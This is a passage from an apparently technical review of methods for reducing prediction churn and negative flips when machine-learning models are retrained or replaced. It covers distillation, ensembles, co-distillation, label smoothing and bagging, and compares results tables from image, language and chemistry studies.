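Jiang and colleagues found that churn tended to rise when they replaced the old model's predictions with true labels wherever it had been wrong. This seems to conflict with the case for focal distillation, but they counted all changes, whereas Yan and colleagues counted only harmful ones. Suppose an old model is right on 70 of 100 inputs, and a team is choosing between three possible replacements:

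| Replacement | Negative flips | Positive flips | Wrong to another wrong class | New accuracy | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 2 | 72% | 12% |
| B | 3 | 11 | 5 | 78% | 19% |
| C | 3 | 5 | 8 | 72% | 16% |

Model A has the lowest churn but the most negative flips. Model B changes more answers mainly because it corrects more mistakes. Model C is as accurate as A and has fewer negative flips, but it often replaces one wrong class with another.

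Positive flips equal negative flips plus the gain in accuracy, so

churn = 2 × negative flips + gain in accuracy + changes between wrong classes.

Churn and negative flips can therefore rank methods differently only if the methods differ in accuracy or in how often they change one wrong answer into another. If two methods are equally accurate on a two-class task, the one with less churn always has fewer negative flips.

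This matters for Jiang and colleagues' result because both tasks they showed it on have two classes. They compared methods that met a minimum accuracy, rather than methods with equal accuracy. If overriding the old model's mistakes made the new model more accurate, some of the extra churn was beneficial. If accuracy stayed the same, negative flips must have risen along with churn, as they did when Yan and colleagues distilled only the correct answers. So the two teams' different measures may explain only part of the apparent conflict.

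### Distilling an ensemble of new models

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, avoid copying the old model altogether. Their method has four steps:

1. Train eight networks of the new design from different random starting weights.
2. Average their class scores for each training image.
3. Train one further network on the labels and the averaged scores, penalising squared differences only for the ten highest-scoring classes.
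4. Put this network into service and discard the other eight.

Ideally, the team has already produced the old model in the same way, from eight networks of the old design.

The method works by reducing random variation. If the score for one class has variance v across training runs, the difference between the scores from two separate runs has variance 2v. The difference between the averages of two groups of eight runs has variance 2v/8, so it is typically about 2.8 times smaller. If the old and new designs give different scores on average, larger groups don't reduce that part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction with 256 separately trained 18-layer networks, and the differences between group averages shrank as expected. They also noticed that many flips between single networks occurred far from the class boundary, because the scores had changed a lot, and that averaging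 mainly removed these flips.

The table compares methods for replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one on ImageNet. Positive flips are again calculated from the error rates.

| Method | New error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips | All changes between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 24.7% | 4.3% | 9.9% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary distillation | 28.4% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
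| Focal distillation | 26.3% | 2.9% | 6.8% | 9.7% |
| ELODI | 23.1% | 2.1% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

ELODI halved the negative flips and kept all the positive ones, the result Yan and colleagues had hoped for. Of the three remedies, ELODI produced the fewest negative flips and ordinary distillation the most, but the order reverses when positive flips are also counted. These figures omit changes from one wrong class to another, but including them probably wouldn't alter the reversed order, since ELODI doesn't train the new network to repeat the old one's mistakes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to focal distillation because its figures match those from Yan and colleagues' experiment, where even the untreated network had a higher error rate (25.9%).

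ELODI also helped across a series of updates. Among networks of 18, 50 and 101 layers, it reduced negative flips between each pair from about 4% to just over 2%, even though no network had learned from an earlier one. On news articles, it reduced negative flips between two fine-tuned BERT models from 0.93% to 0.29%.

Most teams have an old model that wasn't prepared this way. For them, Zhao and colleagues add a second penalty that pulls the new network's scores toward the old one's. Negative flips were then about 2.5%, slightly higher than with a prepared old model. The main drawback is that each update requires training eight extra networks, though running the final model takes the same amount of compute.

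### When an update adds new classes

An update that adds classes puts the old model's correct answers at particular risk, because the new model can confuse the old classes with the new ones. For example, after a "dog" class is added, the model may label a picture "dog" that it used to label "cat" correctly.

Adding training data can make negative flips either rarer or more common. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) repeatedly added labelled pictures and retrained. Accuracy rose throughout, but negative flips between successive models became rarer on CIFAR-10 and more common on CIFAR-100. When they used only five or 20 of CIFAR-100's classes, the flips became rarer, but with 50 or all 100 they became more common. Benkert and colleagues suggest that with many classes, each has few examples, so new ones can shift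 the boundaries between classes more. To reduce negative flips, they look for inputs whose predictions have just changed and are probably wrong, and have people label those next.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, instead change the loss by adding a fixed bonus to the score of every new class during training. Suppose a picture of a cat, an old class, gets a score of 3 for cat and 2 for dog, a new class. If these are the only classes, the probability of cat is 73%. A bonus of 1.5 raises the dog score to 3.5 and lowers the probability of cat to 38%, so training has to push the cat score much further ahead. They remove the bonus when the model is put to use, which leaves the old classes with a larger lead.

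The bonus also makes pictures of new classes easier to classify during training, so the model learns them less well. To counter this, Ricci and colleagues add focal distillation from two teachers, the old model and a new model trained normally on all the classes.

They tested the method by training an 18-layer network on half the classes in a dataset, then updating it to cover all of them. Negative flips are given as a share of the test images from the old classes. Error rates on the new classes are calculated from the other two error rates, since each half of the classes has the same number of test images.

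| Data and method | Negative flips | Error, old classes | Error, new classes | Error, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, untreated | 14.0% | 40.4% | 37.8% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100, focal distillation | 11.9% | 39.4% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ELODI | 10.6% | 38.0% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Margin Preserving Training | 9.3% | 34.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% |
| ImageNet, untreated | 9.2% | 28.4% | 37.4% | 32.9% |
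| ImageNet, focal distillation | 8.1% | 27.7% | 37.7% | 32.7% |
| ImageNet, ELODI | 7.6% | 27.3% | 37.0% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, Margin Preserving Training | 6.1% | 24.7% | 40.8% | 32.8% |

Margin Preserving Training had the fewest negative flips, and its overall error rate was close to the others'. However, it made fewer errors on old classes and more on new ones. Its error rate on new classes was higher than the untreated update's by 4.9 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 on ImageNet. That may suit a team whose users depend on the old classes, but not one updating the model mainly to recognise the new ones.

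A new model that makes fewer errors on the old classes also tends to have fewer negative flips, even if it agrees no better with the old model. Ricci and colleagues allow for this by dividing negative flips by the number expected if the two models erred independently. By this measure, their method is slightly better than ELODI on CIFAR-100 (40.7% against 41.9%) and more clearly better on ImageNet (33.2% against 37.5%). It also needs only one extra network, while ELODI needs eight. The comparison used an ordinary old model rather than one prepared for ELODI, which is realistic but puts ELODI at a disadvantage.

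On ImageNet, the bonus alone reduced negative flips to 7.7% but raised the overall error rate to 34.1%. Adding distillation reduced negative flips to 6.1% and the error rate to 32.8%.

Results like these are best compared within a single paper, because baselines differ between papers. Ricci and colleagues measured 6.1% negative flips when they replaced an 18-layer network trained on half of ImageNet's classes with a 50-layer network trained on all of them, using no method to reduce flips. Zhao and colleagues measured 14.1% for the same kind of replacement.

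### Fine-tuned language models

Xie and colleagues used an even more selective rule than focal distillation. When fine-tuning a new language model, they applied the distillation penalty only to training examples the old model got right and the new one was currently getting wrong. Averaged over seven tasks, negative flips fell from 4.3% to 3.0% of inputs when BERT-base replaced another BERT-base, and from 4.6% to 2.9% when BERT-large replaced BERT-base.

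The improvement came almost entirely from tasks with little data. On the three tasks with at least 100,000 training examples, the average went from 2.7% to 2.8% for BERT-base and from 3.1% to 2.9% for BERT-large. Xie and colleagues' method may therefore help little when a team has plenty of data. Some of the small tasks also have only a few hundred test examples, so a difference of several percentage points there can come from a dozen answers.

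Replacing the pretrained model underneath a fine-tuned one is particularly risky. For tasks with structured outputs, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* reports that this change caused more negative flips than adding training data did. Developers often adapt a large language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When they switch to a new base model, they have to train the adapter again. Echterhoff and colleagues designed MUSCLE for this kind of update.

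MUSCLE takes the adapter that a team would normally train for the new base model and trains it further, with the old and new fine-tuned models as teachers. At each token, the training target is the new model's probabilities if the model in training already predicts the correct token, and the old model's if it doesn't. Echterhoff and colleagues tested this on updates of Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi models, among others. The table covers two tasks, choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

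| Update and task | Accuracy of new model, normal and MUSCLE | Negative flips (all inputs), normal and MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.9%, 79.5% | 10.3%, 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 78.0%, 77.9% | 3.1%, 3.3% |
| Llama 1 to 2, GSM8K | 33.1%, 36.7% | 8.5%, 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 48.2%, 50.7% | 5.9%, 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 30.0%, 27.0% | 2.0%, 2.0% |

In the most successful case, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, negative flips fell by 41% and positive flips rose from 10.4% to 12.9%. Higher accuracy accounts for part of the drop in negative flips. As a share of the number expected if the two models' errors were independent, negative flips fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combined the knowledge of two models, much as an ensemble does. If so, another teacher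 of similar quality might have brought some of the same benefit.

MUSCLE worked best when the old and new models were about equally accurate. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, so its successor could learn little from it, and imitating it lowered the successor's accuracy. The method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which rules out updates such as Llama 2 to Llama 3.

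Echterhoff and colleagues also tried copying the old model only where it was right. On questions about everyday physics, this reduced negative flips by 20%, compared with 26% for copying it everywhere and 34% for MUSCLE's rule. As with Yan and colleagues' image networks, copying only the old model's correct answers preserved fewer of them than copying all its answers.

### Averaging the old and new weights

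*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler method for updates that add training data. They first train the new model, then average its weights with the old model's. If a weight is 0.20 in the old model and 0.40 in the new one, and the new model counts for three quarters of the average, the final weight is 0.35. A larger share for the old model should reduce negative flips but also lose more of what the new model learned.

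Schumann and colleagues report fewer negative flips with no loss of the new model's accuracy. The result is a single model, so it needs no extra compute to run. They also tried to reduce negative flips further by giving some weights more importance than others and by averaging in several new models.

Weight averaging requires both models to have the same architecture and the loss to stay low between their two sets of weights. The loss often doesn't stay low between networks trained separately from random starting weights, so the method is most promising when both versions come from the same pretrained model, or when the new one continues training from the old one's weights.

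### Adding a new behaviour without changing old answers

Some updates are meant to add a behaviour, such as declining to answer when a question has no valid answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (November 2026) describes ReFrain, a method that does this without changing the model's weights. A small classifier uses the model's scores for the first token to estimate whether a question about an image is answerable. If its estimate is below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". The threshold is the highest one that keeps the loss of correct answers on held-out questions within a chosen limit.

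The table shows results for a small Qwen model on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions. Before the update, the model correctly declined to answer 54.6% of the unanswerable ones.

| Method | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, budget of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
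| Same classifier, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Further training (CLIP-UP EmbLoRA) | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |

Further training lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 percentage points, because the 41 mistakes it corrected offset most of the 62 correct answers it lost. ReFrain can lose a correct answer only by declining to give it, which makes losses easy to limit, but it can't correct any of the model's mistakes.

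This approach doesn't help when a team replaces a whole component with one built elsewhere. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies what happens when an independently trained retriever (the part of a system that finds relevant documents) replaces an existing one. It measures which queries get worse results but doesn't try to prevent this.

### Updates that lose resistance to attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an updated model can lose resistance to such attacks on particular inputs even if it is more resistant on average. The paper calls each loss a robustness negative flip, which occurs when an attack on the old model fails to make it misclassify an input but a separate attack designed for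 the new model succeeds on that input.

One comparison covered seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all built to resist attacks that change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. When a more resistant model replaced a less resistant one, about 2% to 6% of the test images were robustness negative flips.

Angioni and colleagues then trained the new model further to try to reduce both kinds of negative flip. The table shows averages for the ten updates with the most robustness negative flips, out of the 14 where the new model was both more accurate and more resistant.

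| Method | Error on normal images | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement only | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| Focal distillation | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| Focal distillation on attacked images | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| Robustness-congruent training | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

In experiments by Angioni and colleagues, focal distillation more than halved ordinary negative flips but more than tripled robustness negative flips. In the worst case, the error rate under attack rose from 41% to 84%. Tests on normal images alone would have shown a clear improvement. The harm probably came mostly from further training on normal images, which tends to erode resistance to attacks, rather than from distillation itself. The study did not include further training without distillation, which would have separated the two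 effects.

Their own method, robustness-congruent training, uses attacked images throughout. Like MUSCLE and Margin Preserving Training, it has two teachers. The model learns to match the more resistant new model on all attacked images, and to match the old model only on those the old model classifies correctly. The method reduced ordinary negative flips by about a third. Robustness negative flips fell by only 0.18 percentage points, fewer than four of the 2,000 test images per update, so the method mostly avoids making that problem worse.

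## Do ensembles and joint training make retrained models agree?

Distillation from an old model trains a new model to match the old one. A team can instead try to make its training procedure more repeatable, so that any two models it produces agree more often. An ensemble averages out some of the differences between runs, while co-distillation discourages them during training.

### Why averaging steadies predictions

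Suppose a model's probability for class A exceeds its probability for class B by 0.1 on average, but this lead varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the lead follows a normal distribution, B has the higher probability in 31% of runs. Averaging the predictions of K independent runs keeps the mean lead at 0.1 and divides the standard deviation by √K.

| Models averaged | Standard deviation of the lead | Churn between two such ensembles | Error if A is correct | Error if B is correct |
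|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 43% | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 27% | 16% | 84% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 4% | 2% | 98% |

Averaging an ensemble's predictions reduces the effect of differences between its members and keeps what they have in common, so churn falls just as much when most members make the same mistake as when most are right.

*Wisdom of the Ensemble* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result that doesn't depend on the normal distribution. If the members of two equal-sized ensembles are paired off, the distance between the ensembles' averaged predictions on any input is at most the average distance between the paired members' predictions. This holds because the difference between the averages is the average of the pairs' differences, and differences in opposite directions partly cancel.

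If the old and new versions of every member differ in the same direction by the same amount, the differences don't cancel, and the ensemble's predictions change as much as its members' do. The result also applies only to probabilities, so an ensemble can change its label even when none of its members do. Suppose one member gives A a probability of 0.90 in both versions, while another gives it 0.15 in the old version and 0.05 in the new one. Neither member changes its label, but their average falls from 0.525 to 0.475, so the ensemble switches from A to B.

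Ensembles substantially reduce run-to-run churn. Bahri and Jiang averaged the predictions of five networks trained on the same data. Across six tasks, churn was 51% to 76% lower between ensembles from separate runs than between single networks. It fell from 14.6% to 6.6% on SVHN and from 2.3% to 0.5% on detecting fraudulent websites. Accuracy rose on five of the six tasks. None of the single-model methods they tested reduced churn as much, but an ensemble of five takes five times the computation to train and to run.

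### Training two models together

Co-distillation aims for a similar benefit without the cost of running several models. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained two networks with different starting weights to minimise

loss = label loss of model 1 + label loss of model 2 + β × [KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)],

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the same input, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the team keeps either model and discards the other. Training costs twice as much as usual, but running the model costs the same.

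Anil and colleagues proposed an earlier version in 2018, in which each model is trained to match the other's recent predictions, which are held fixed. Bhojanapalli and colleagues instead adjust both models together to reduce the difference between their predictions. They also raise β gradually from zero, because predictions from models that have barely begun training are poor training signals.

The penalty applies only to the two models in a pair, but the reported churn is between models from separate pairs, and the loss doesn't guarantee that those will agree. However, if a prediction depends on one model's starting weights, its partner probably won't share it, so the penalty should discourage such predictions in every pair.

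The table shows the results on two datasets. Costs are multiples of those for a single network.

| Method | Training cost | Running cost | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 churn | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 76.0% | 15.2% |
| Ensemble of two | 2 | 2 | 76.3% | 20.2% | 77.2% | 11.1% |
| Distilled from an ensemble of two | 3 | 1 | 76.3% | 18.9% | 75.8% | 12.9% |
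| Co-distillation, 2018 version | 2 | 1 | 75.1% | 19.6% | 76.1% | 11.6% |
| Co-distillation, new version | 2 | 1 | 76.6% | 17.7% | 76.7% | 11.5% |

The new version of co-distillation reduced churn by 34% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on ImageNet. It did better than distilling an ensemble, which requires training three networks. The error rate fell by only 12% on CIFAR-100 and 3% on ImageNet, so greater accuracy explains only part of the drop in churn. The networks must also have made more of the same mistakes.

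Co-distillation also reduced churn on SVHN, from 14.3% to 8.5%, and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, from 27.0% to 21.7%. The 2018 version barely reduced churn on iNaturalist (to 26.9%), although it did nearly as well as the new version on ImageNet.

A team that mainly wants to avoid negative flips might prefer distillation from an ensemble to co-distillation. On CIFAR-100, 11.4% of a single network's correct predictions changed between runs, compared with 9.1% after co-distillation and 7.8% after distillation from an ensemble. Multiplying these rates by accuracy gives negative flips on 8.4%, 7.0% and 5.9% of all inputs. Co-distillation had lower total churn than ensemble distillation because it stabilised more of the wrong predictions.

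Bahri and Jiang found smaller benefits from co-distillation. On SVHN, with the same type of network, it reduced churn only from 14.6% to 12.5%. This may be because they chose the most accurate setting of each method and used churn only to break near-ties, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest churn.

### Co-distillation for spoken commands

Hidey and colleagues also tested ensembles of three models and co-distillation with two. The table again gives the share of requests on which all ten training runs agreed.

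| Training data and method | TOP | TOPv2 | MTOP | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, single model | 75.5% | 78.2% | 73.6% | 80.3% |
| Original, co-distillation | 80.4% | 83.0% | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Original, ensemble | 86.2% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| Random errors, single model | 71.6% | 76.0% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| Random errors, co-distillation | 78.9% | 78.9% | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Random errors, ensemble | 80.6% | 83.9% | 65.2% | 70.5% |
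| Systematic errors, single model | 65.1% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 60.4% |
| Systematic errors, co-distillation | 78.5% | 75.9% | 61.5% | 72.2% |
| Systematic errors, ensemble | 74.5% | 79.8% | 75.8% | 74.5% |

Co-distillation always raised agreement, though sometimes by only about a point. Ensembles usually did better, especially on long commands, where there are more chances for a word to differ. But co-distillation beat the ensemble by four points on TOP with systematic label errors. Hidey and colleagues suggest that co-distillation can make models less likely to fit bad labels during training, whereas an ensemble only averages models that have already learned from those labels.

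Some of co-distillation's success on the original data depended on label smoothing. On TOPv2, co-distillation without smoothing raised agreement only from 78.5% to 79.5%. Adding smoothing raised it to 83.0%, although smoothing alone had no effect on agreement.

### Making models more confident

Because larger confidence margins make flips less likely, Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried two regularisers, which are extra terms in the loss, to increase confidence. One is based on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities:

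loss = (1 − α) × label loss + α × entropy, where entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, so this loss is lower for the more confident prediction. The other regulariser favours probabilities far from an even split. Neither uses the true label, so both also increase confidence in wrong answers.

This can widen the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The last two columns of the table give the average gap in percentage points.

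| Method | CIFAR-100 churn | ImageNet churn | CIFAR-100 confidence gap | ImageNet confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 26.8% | 15.2% | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| Entropy | 26.6% | 14.9% | 17.4 | 6.2 |
| Distance from an even split | 25.6% | 15.3% | 21.8 | 6.5 |
| Co-distillation | 17.7% | 11.5% | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| Co-distillation and a regulariser | 17.1% | 11.1% | 11.6 | 3.9 |

Used alone, the regularisers hardly reduced churn and made confidence less reliable, probably because a model can become more confident without changing any answers. If a model doubles its scores for two classes from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, the first class's probability rises from 73% to 88%, but the prediction stays the same. Another run that predicted the second class could become more confident in the same way, and the two would still disagree.

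Adding a regulariser to co-distillation reduced churn slightly further on all five datasets. On ImageNet, it also undid co-distillation's improvement to the confidence gap.

Weight decay, a more common regulariser that pulls weights toward zero, had a larger effect. Without it, the single networks' churn on CIFAR-100 was 32.2% instead of 26.8%, and their accuracy was nearly five points lower. Ordinary tuning for accuracy can therefore reduce churn considerably. But Prastalo and Jablonka varied weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.1 on three chemistry datasets and detected no effect on cross-sample churn.

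### Smoothing labels with similar examples

Ordinary label smoothing treats every training example alike. Bahri and Jiang proposed a version that also takes account of similar examples. They first train a network normally and use its class scores to find each example's k nearest neighbours in the training data. They then train a second network on

target = (1 − a) × true label + a × [b × even split + (1 − b) × average label of the neighbours].

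Suppose a picture is labelled "cat", but only two of its ten neighbours are labelled "cat" and the other eight "dog". With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the target for "cat" is 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.48, so the second network learns to slightly prefer "dog". Ordinary smoothing with the same a would give "cat" a target of 0.6. The local version can thus outweigh a label that looks like an error, which should make training less sensitive to individual labels.

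| Task | Untreated | Label smoothing | Local smoothing | Mixup | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 14.6% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 9.1% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | 7.3% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| High cheekbones (CelebA) | 10.2% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.0% |
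| Fraudulent websites | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Local smoothing produced less churn than ordinary smoothing on every task, but its advantage over mixup, which trains on blended examples, was small or absent. Bahri and Jiang tried 180 combinations of settings for local smoothing and four for mixup. With only five runs per setting, the larger search was more likely to find a good result by luck.

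Local smoothing can also do harm with badly chosen settings. On SVHN, churn was 20.5% with a = 0.5, b = 0.9 and k = 10, compared with 14.6% for the untreated network. With a = 0.005, churn was 28.0% and accuracy was 13 points lower than without smoothing. The targets at that setting are almost the same as the original labels and shouldn't have such a large effect, so something else in those runs probably went wrong or differed from the untreated runs.

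Smoothing reduces a model's confidence and the entropy penalty increases it, yet both can reduce churn, so a method's effect on the margin doesn't reliably predict its effect on churn. Smoothing may work mainly by making the network less likely to fit every label exactly.

### When the training data changes

The experiments above kept the training data fixed. Prastalo and Jablonka trained small networks from scratch on nine chemistry datasets, using a new random resample of the training molecules for each retraining. Between 8.0% and 21.8% of the predicted labels changed, while accuracy moved by only a few points.

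They tested three methods that average over randomness in training but not over data:

- an ensemble of five networks trained on the same resample
- dropout left on during use, with the average of 20 predictions
- an average of one network's weights over the second half of training.

None reduced churn consistently. Compared with a single network, the changes ranged from a 22.3% reduction to a 12.5% increase.

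They also tested bagging, which trains each member of an ensemble on a different resample of the training data. The table gives churn between retrainings, averaged from the published figures for three ways of splitting each dataset into training and test molecules. The last column shows their own method, twin-bootstrap.

| What the model predicts | Training molecules | Single network | Same-resample ensemble of five | Bagging, two | Bagging, five | Twin-bootstrap |
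|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | 304 | 16.8% | 16.5% | 12.7% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Breakdown by the enzyme CYP2D6 | 427 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Blocking of P-glycoprotein | 780 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Blocking of the enzyme BACE | 968 | 15.6% | 15.3% | 11.7% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| A property of light-emitting molecules | 1,007 | 13.4% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
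| Heat resistance of porous crystals | 1,251 | 21.8% | 17.6% | 16.0% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Entry into the brain (BBB-Martins) | 1,300 | 8.3% | 7.9% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Entry into the brain (BBBP) | 1,305 | 8.3% | 8.1% | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Mutations | 4,658 | 15.7% | 15.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% | 6.9% |

Bagging with five networks reduced churn by 40% to 54%, with no loss of accuracy. The paper describes its summary figures as averages over three splits, but they match only one split. The average reduction over all three was 43% to 52%, which supports the same conclusion.

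The example of the varying lead shows why the same-resample ensembles failed. The lead's variance was 0.04 (the square of 0.2). Suppose 0.03 of this comes from the data and 0.01 from the seed. All the members of a same-resample ensemble share the effect of the data, so averaging 16 of them reduces the variance only to 0.03 + 0.01/16 = 0.031. Churn then falls from 43% to 41%, rather than to 4%. A method reduces churn when it averages over whatever differs between the versions.

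### Twin-bootstrap

Twin-bootstrap combines bagging with co-distillation. It trains two networks together, each on the labels of its own resample, and adds a penalty for differences between their predictions on examples from both:

loss = label loss of A on resample A + label loss of B on resample B + λ × divergence between A and B.

Unlike co-distillation, twin-bootstrap keeps both networks and averages their predictions. With λ = 0, it is ordinary bagging with two networks, and it takes about the same computation at any λ, so bagging two networks is the fair comparison. Based on the averages in the table, twin-bootstrap had lower churn than two bagged networks on all nine datasets, by 5% to 76%, with a median of 42%. It also had lower churn than five bagged networks on six of the nine.

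It also made the models' shortlists of the ten most promising molecules more stable. The average overlap between the lists from two retrainings was 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.03 to 0.56 for single networks.

Prastalo and Jablonka chose λ on the BACE data, taking the largest value they tried that kept accuracy within two percentage points of a single network's. They then used this value, 300, on all nine datasets. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points. On the porous crystals, churn dropped by a large amount, but accuracy fell by 7.1 points. When they tuned λ separately for the crystals, they got a value of about 15. Accuracy recovered, and churn was still 9.2 points lower than with a single network.

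The right λ also depends on the type of model. With λ = 300, accuracy fell by 16 points for a graph network trained on molecules and by about 26 points for a pretrained image network. Reapplying the same selection rule gave λ = 10 for both, which cut churn by about half with little change in accuracy. Bagging, which has no such setting to tune, reduced the graph network's churn from 23.0% to 10.6% and raised its accuracy by 4.5 points.

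The methods ranked similarly when the models predicted numbers, such as how well a molecule dissolves. Twin-bootstrap reduced the average change between retrainings by 39% to 42%, compared with 29% to 32% for two bagged networks and 55% to 58% for five.

### Does resampling exaggerate the benefit?

The test design probably makes bagging look better than it would with new data, because all the resamples come from one fixed pool of molecules. A single network or a same-resample ensemble trains on about 63% of that pool, but two resamples together contain about 86% of it and five contain over 99%. Two bagged ensembles of five have therefore trained on almost the same molecules. With enough members, their predictions would become identical even if the pool were unrepresentative.

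A laboratory that collects a new set of molecules would draw every resample for its bagged ensemble from that set, so any peculiarity of the set would affect all the members. A stricter test would split the data into halves, apply bagging within each half and compare the results. Bagging would probably still have some benefit. Random forests usually train their trees on resamples too, and in Nikolaou's test with artificial data, forests trained on separate samples disagreed on only 1.4% of inputs.

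Prastalo and Jablonka also varied how much data the twin networks share. Churn fell by 10.1 points on average when the two networks trained on separate halves of the data, by 7.7 with independent resamples and by 5.3 when both used the same resample. They attribute this pattern to the overlap between the networks' data. But when the overlap is smaller, the pair also trains on more of the available data, which could explain the pattern too. With separate halves, accuracy fell by more than five points on two of the 11 datasets.

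The penalty for disagreement must itself have helped produce the 5.3-point reduction, because both networks trained on only one resample and wider coverage of the pool can't explain it. Same-resample ensembles, which were also limited to one resample, barely reduced churn. The penalty probably kept the networks from fitting details that mattered only in that resample. Cross-sample churn can therefore be reduced without averaging over different data.

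### Agreement with a particular old model

A repeatable training procedure doesn't remove the quirks of a model already in use. In the example at the start of this section, two single models disagree 43% of the time and two ensembles of 16 disagree 4% of the time. A single old model and a new ensemble disagree 32% of the time, because the ensemble nearly always predicts A but there is a 31% chance that the old model predicts B. ELODI has the same limit, which is why it works better when the team also trained the old model with it.

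Adam and colleagues make a similar objection to co-distillation. It changes how the old model is trained, so it can't be applied once that model is in use. Ensembles designed to reduce churn likewise use a group of models for both the old and new versions.

Jiang and colleagues adapted co-distillation to this task by training two new networks together, both starting from the old model's weights. On CIFAR-10, co-distillation had the second-lowest churn, at 44.6%, against 29.1% for distillation from the old model. Distillation from the old model also did better on all 23 other datasets in the same two comparisons. On six of the 12 image datasets, no setting of co-distillation was as accurate as plain retraining. Starting from the old weights may partly explain this, since that alone lowered accuracy on all six. But the penalty in co-distillation only pulls the two new networks toward each other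 and doesn't use the old model's predictions.

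## Can changed answers be predicted and handled at deployment?

After a new model is trained, its operator can limit the harm from changed answers by having people check them or by keeping the old model's answers. Both require a way to tell which answers are at risk of changing.

### Ranking inputs with an extra retraining

If retraining changes a prediction once, another retraining is likely to change it again. Prastalo and Jablonka therefore ranked the test molecules in their chemistry datasets by how often their predictions differed between retrained models. When the ranking used all ten retrainings, the top 30% of molecules accounted for 58% to 100% of all flips, depending on the dataset. With only one extra retraining, which is all that most teams would run, the share was 48% to 83%. A random 30% would contain 30% of the flips. The paper's introduction gives the higher range for a single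 extra retraining, but its detailed results show that this range comes from using all ten.

Prastalo and Jablonka also compared disagreement with the entropy of a single model's probabilities, which requires no extra computation. The 10% of molecules with the highest disagreement contained 25% to 60% of flips, while the 10% with the highest entropy contained 21% to 47%. Ranking by disagreement captured more flips on every dataset, by 1 to 13 percentage points.

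However, this comparison probably used all ten retrainings too. Ten models can split no more evenly than five to five on a molecule, so no ranking of the porous crystals could put more than 25.5% of the flips in the top tenth. The published figure is 24.6%. A single extra retraining is unlikely to come that close to the limit, because it only divides molecules into changed and unchanged. Its result for the top 30% of the crystals implies that it would capture about 19% of the flips in the top tenth, slightly less than entropy's 21%. It is therefore unclear whether one extra retraining is worthwhile when a team can review only a few predictions.

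The ranking can help a team decide which predictions to check, but not which answer is right. It also misses mistakes that every retrained model repeats. Rare classes deserve extra attention because, on the three datasets with the most uneven classes, flips were two to four times as common among molecules of the rarer class.

### Predicting which correct answers a language model will lose

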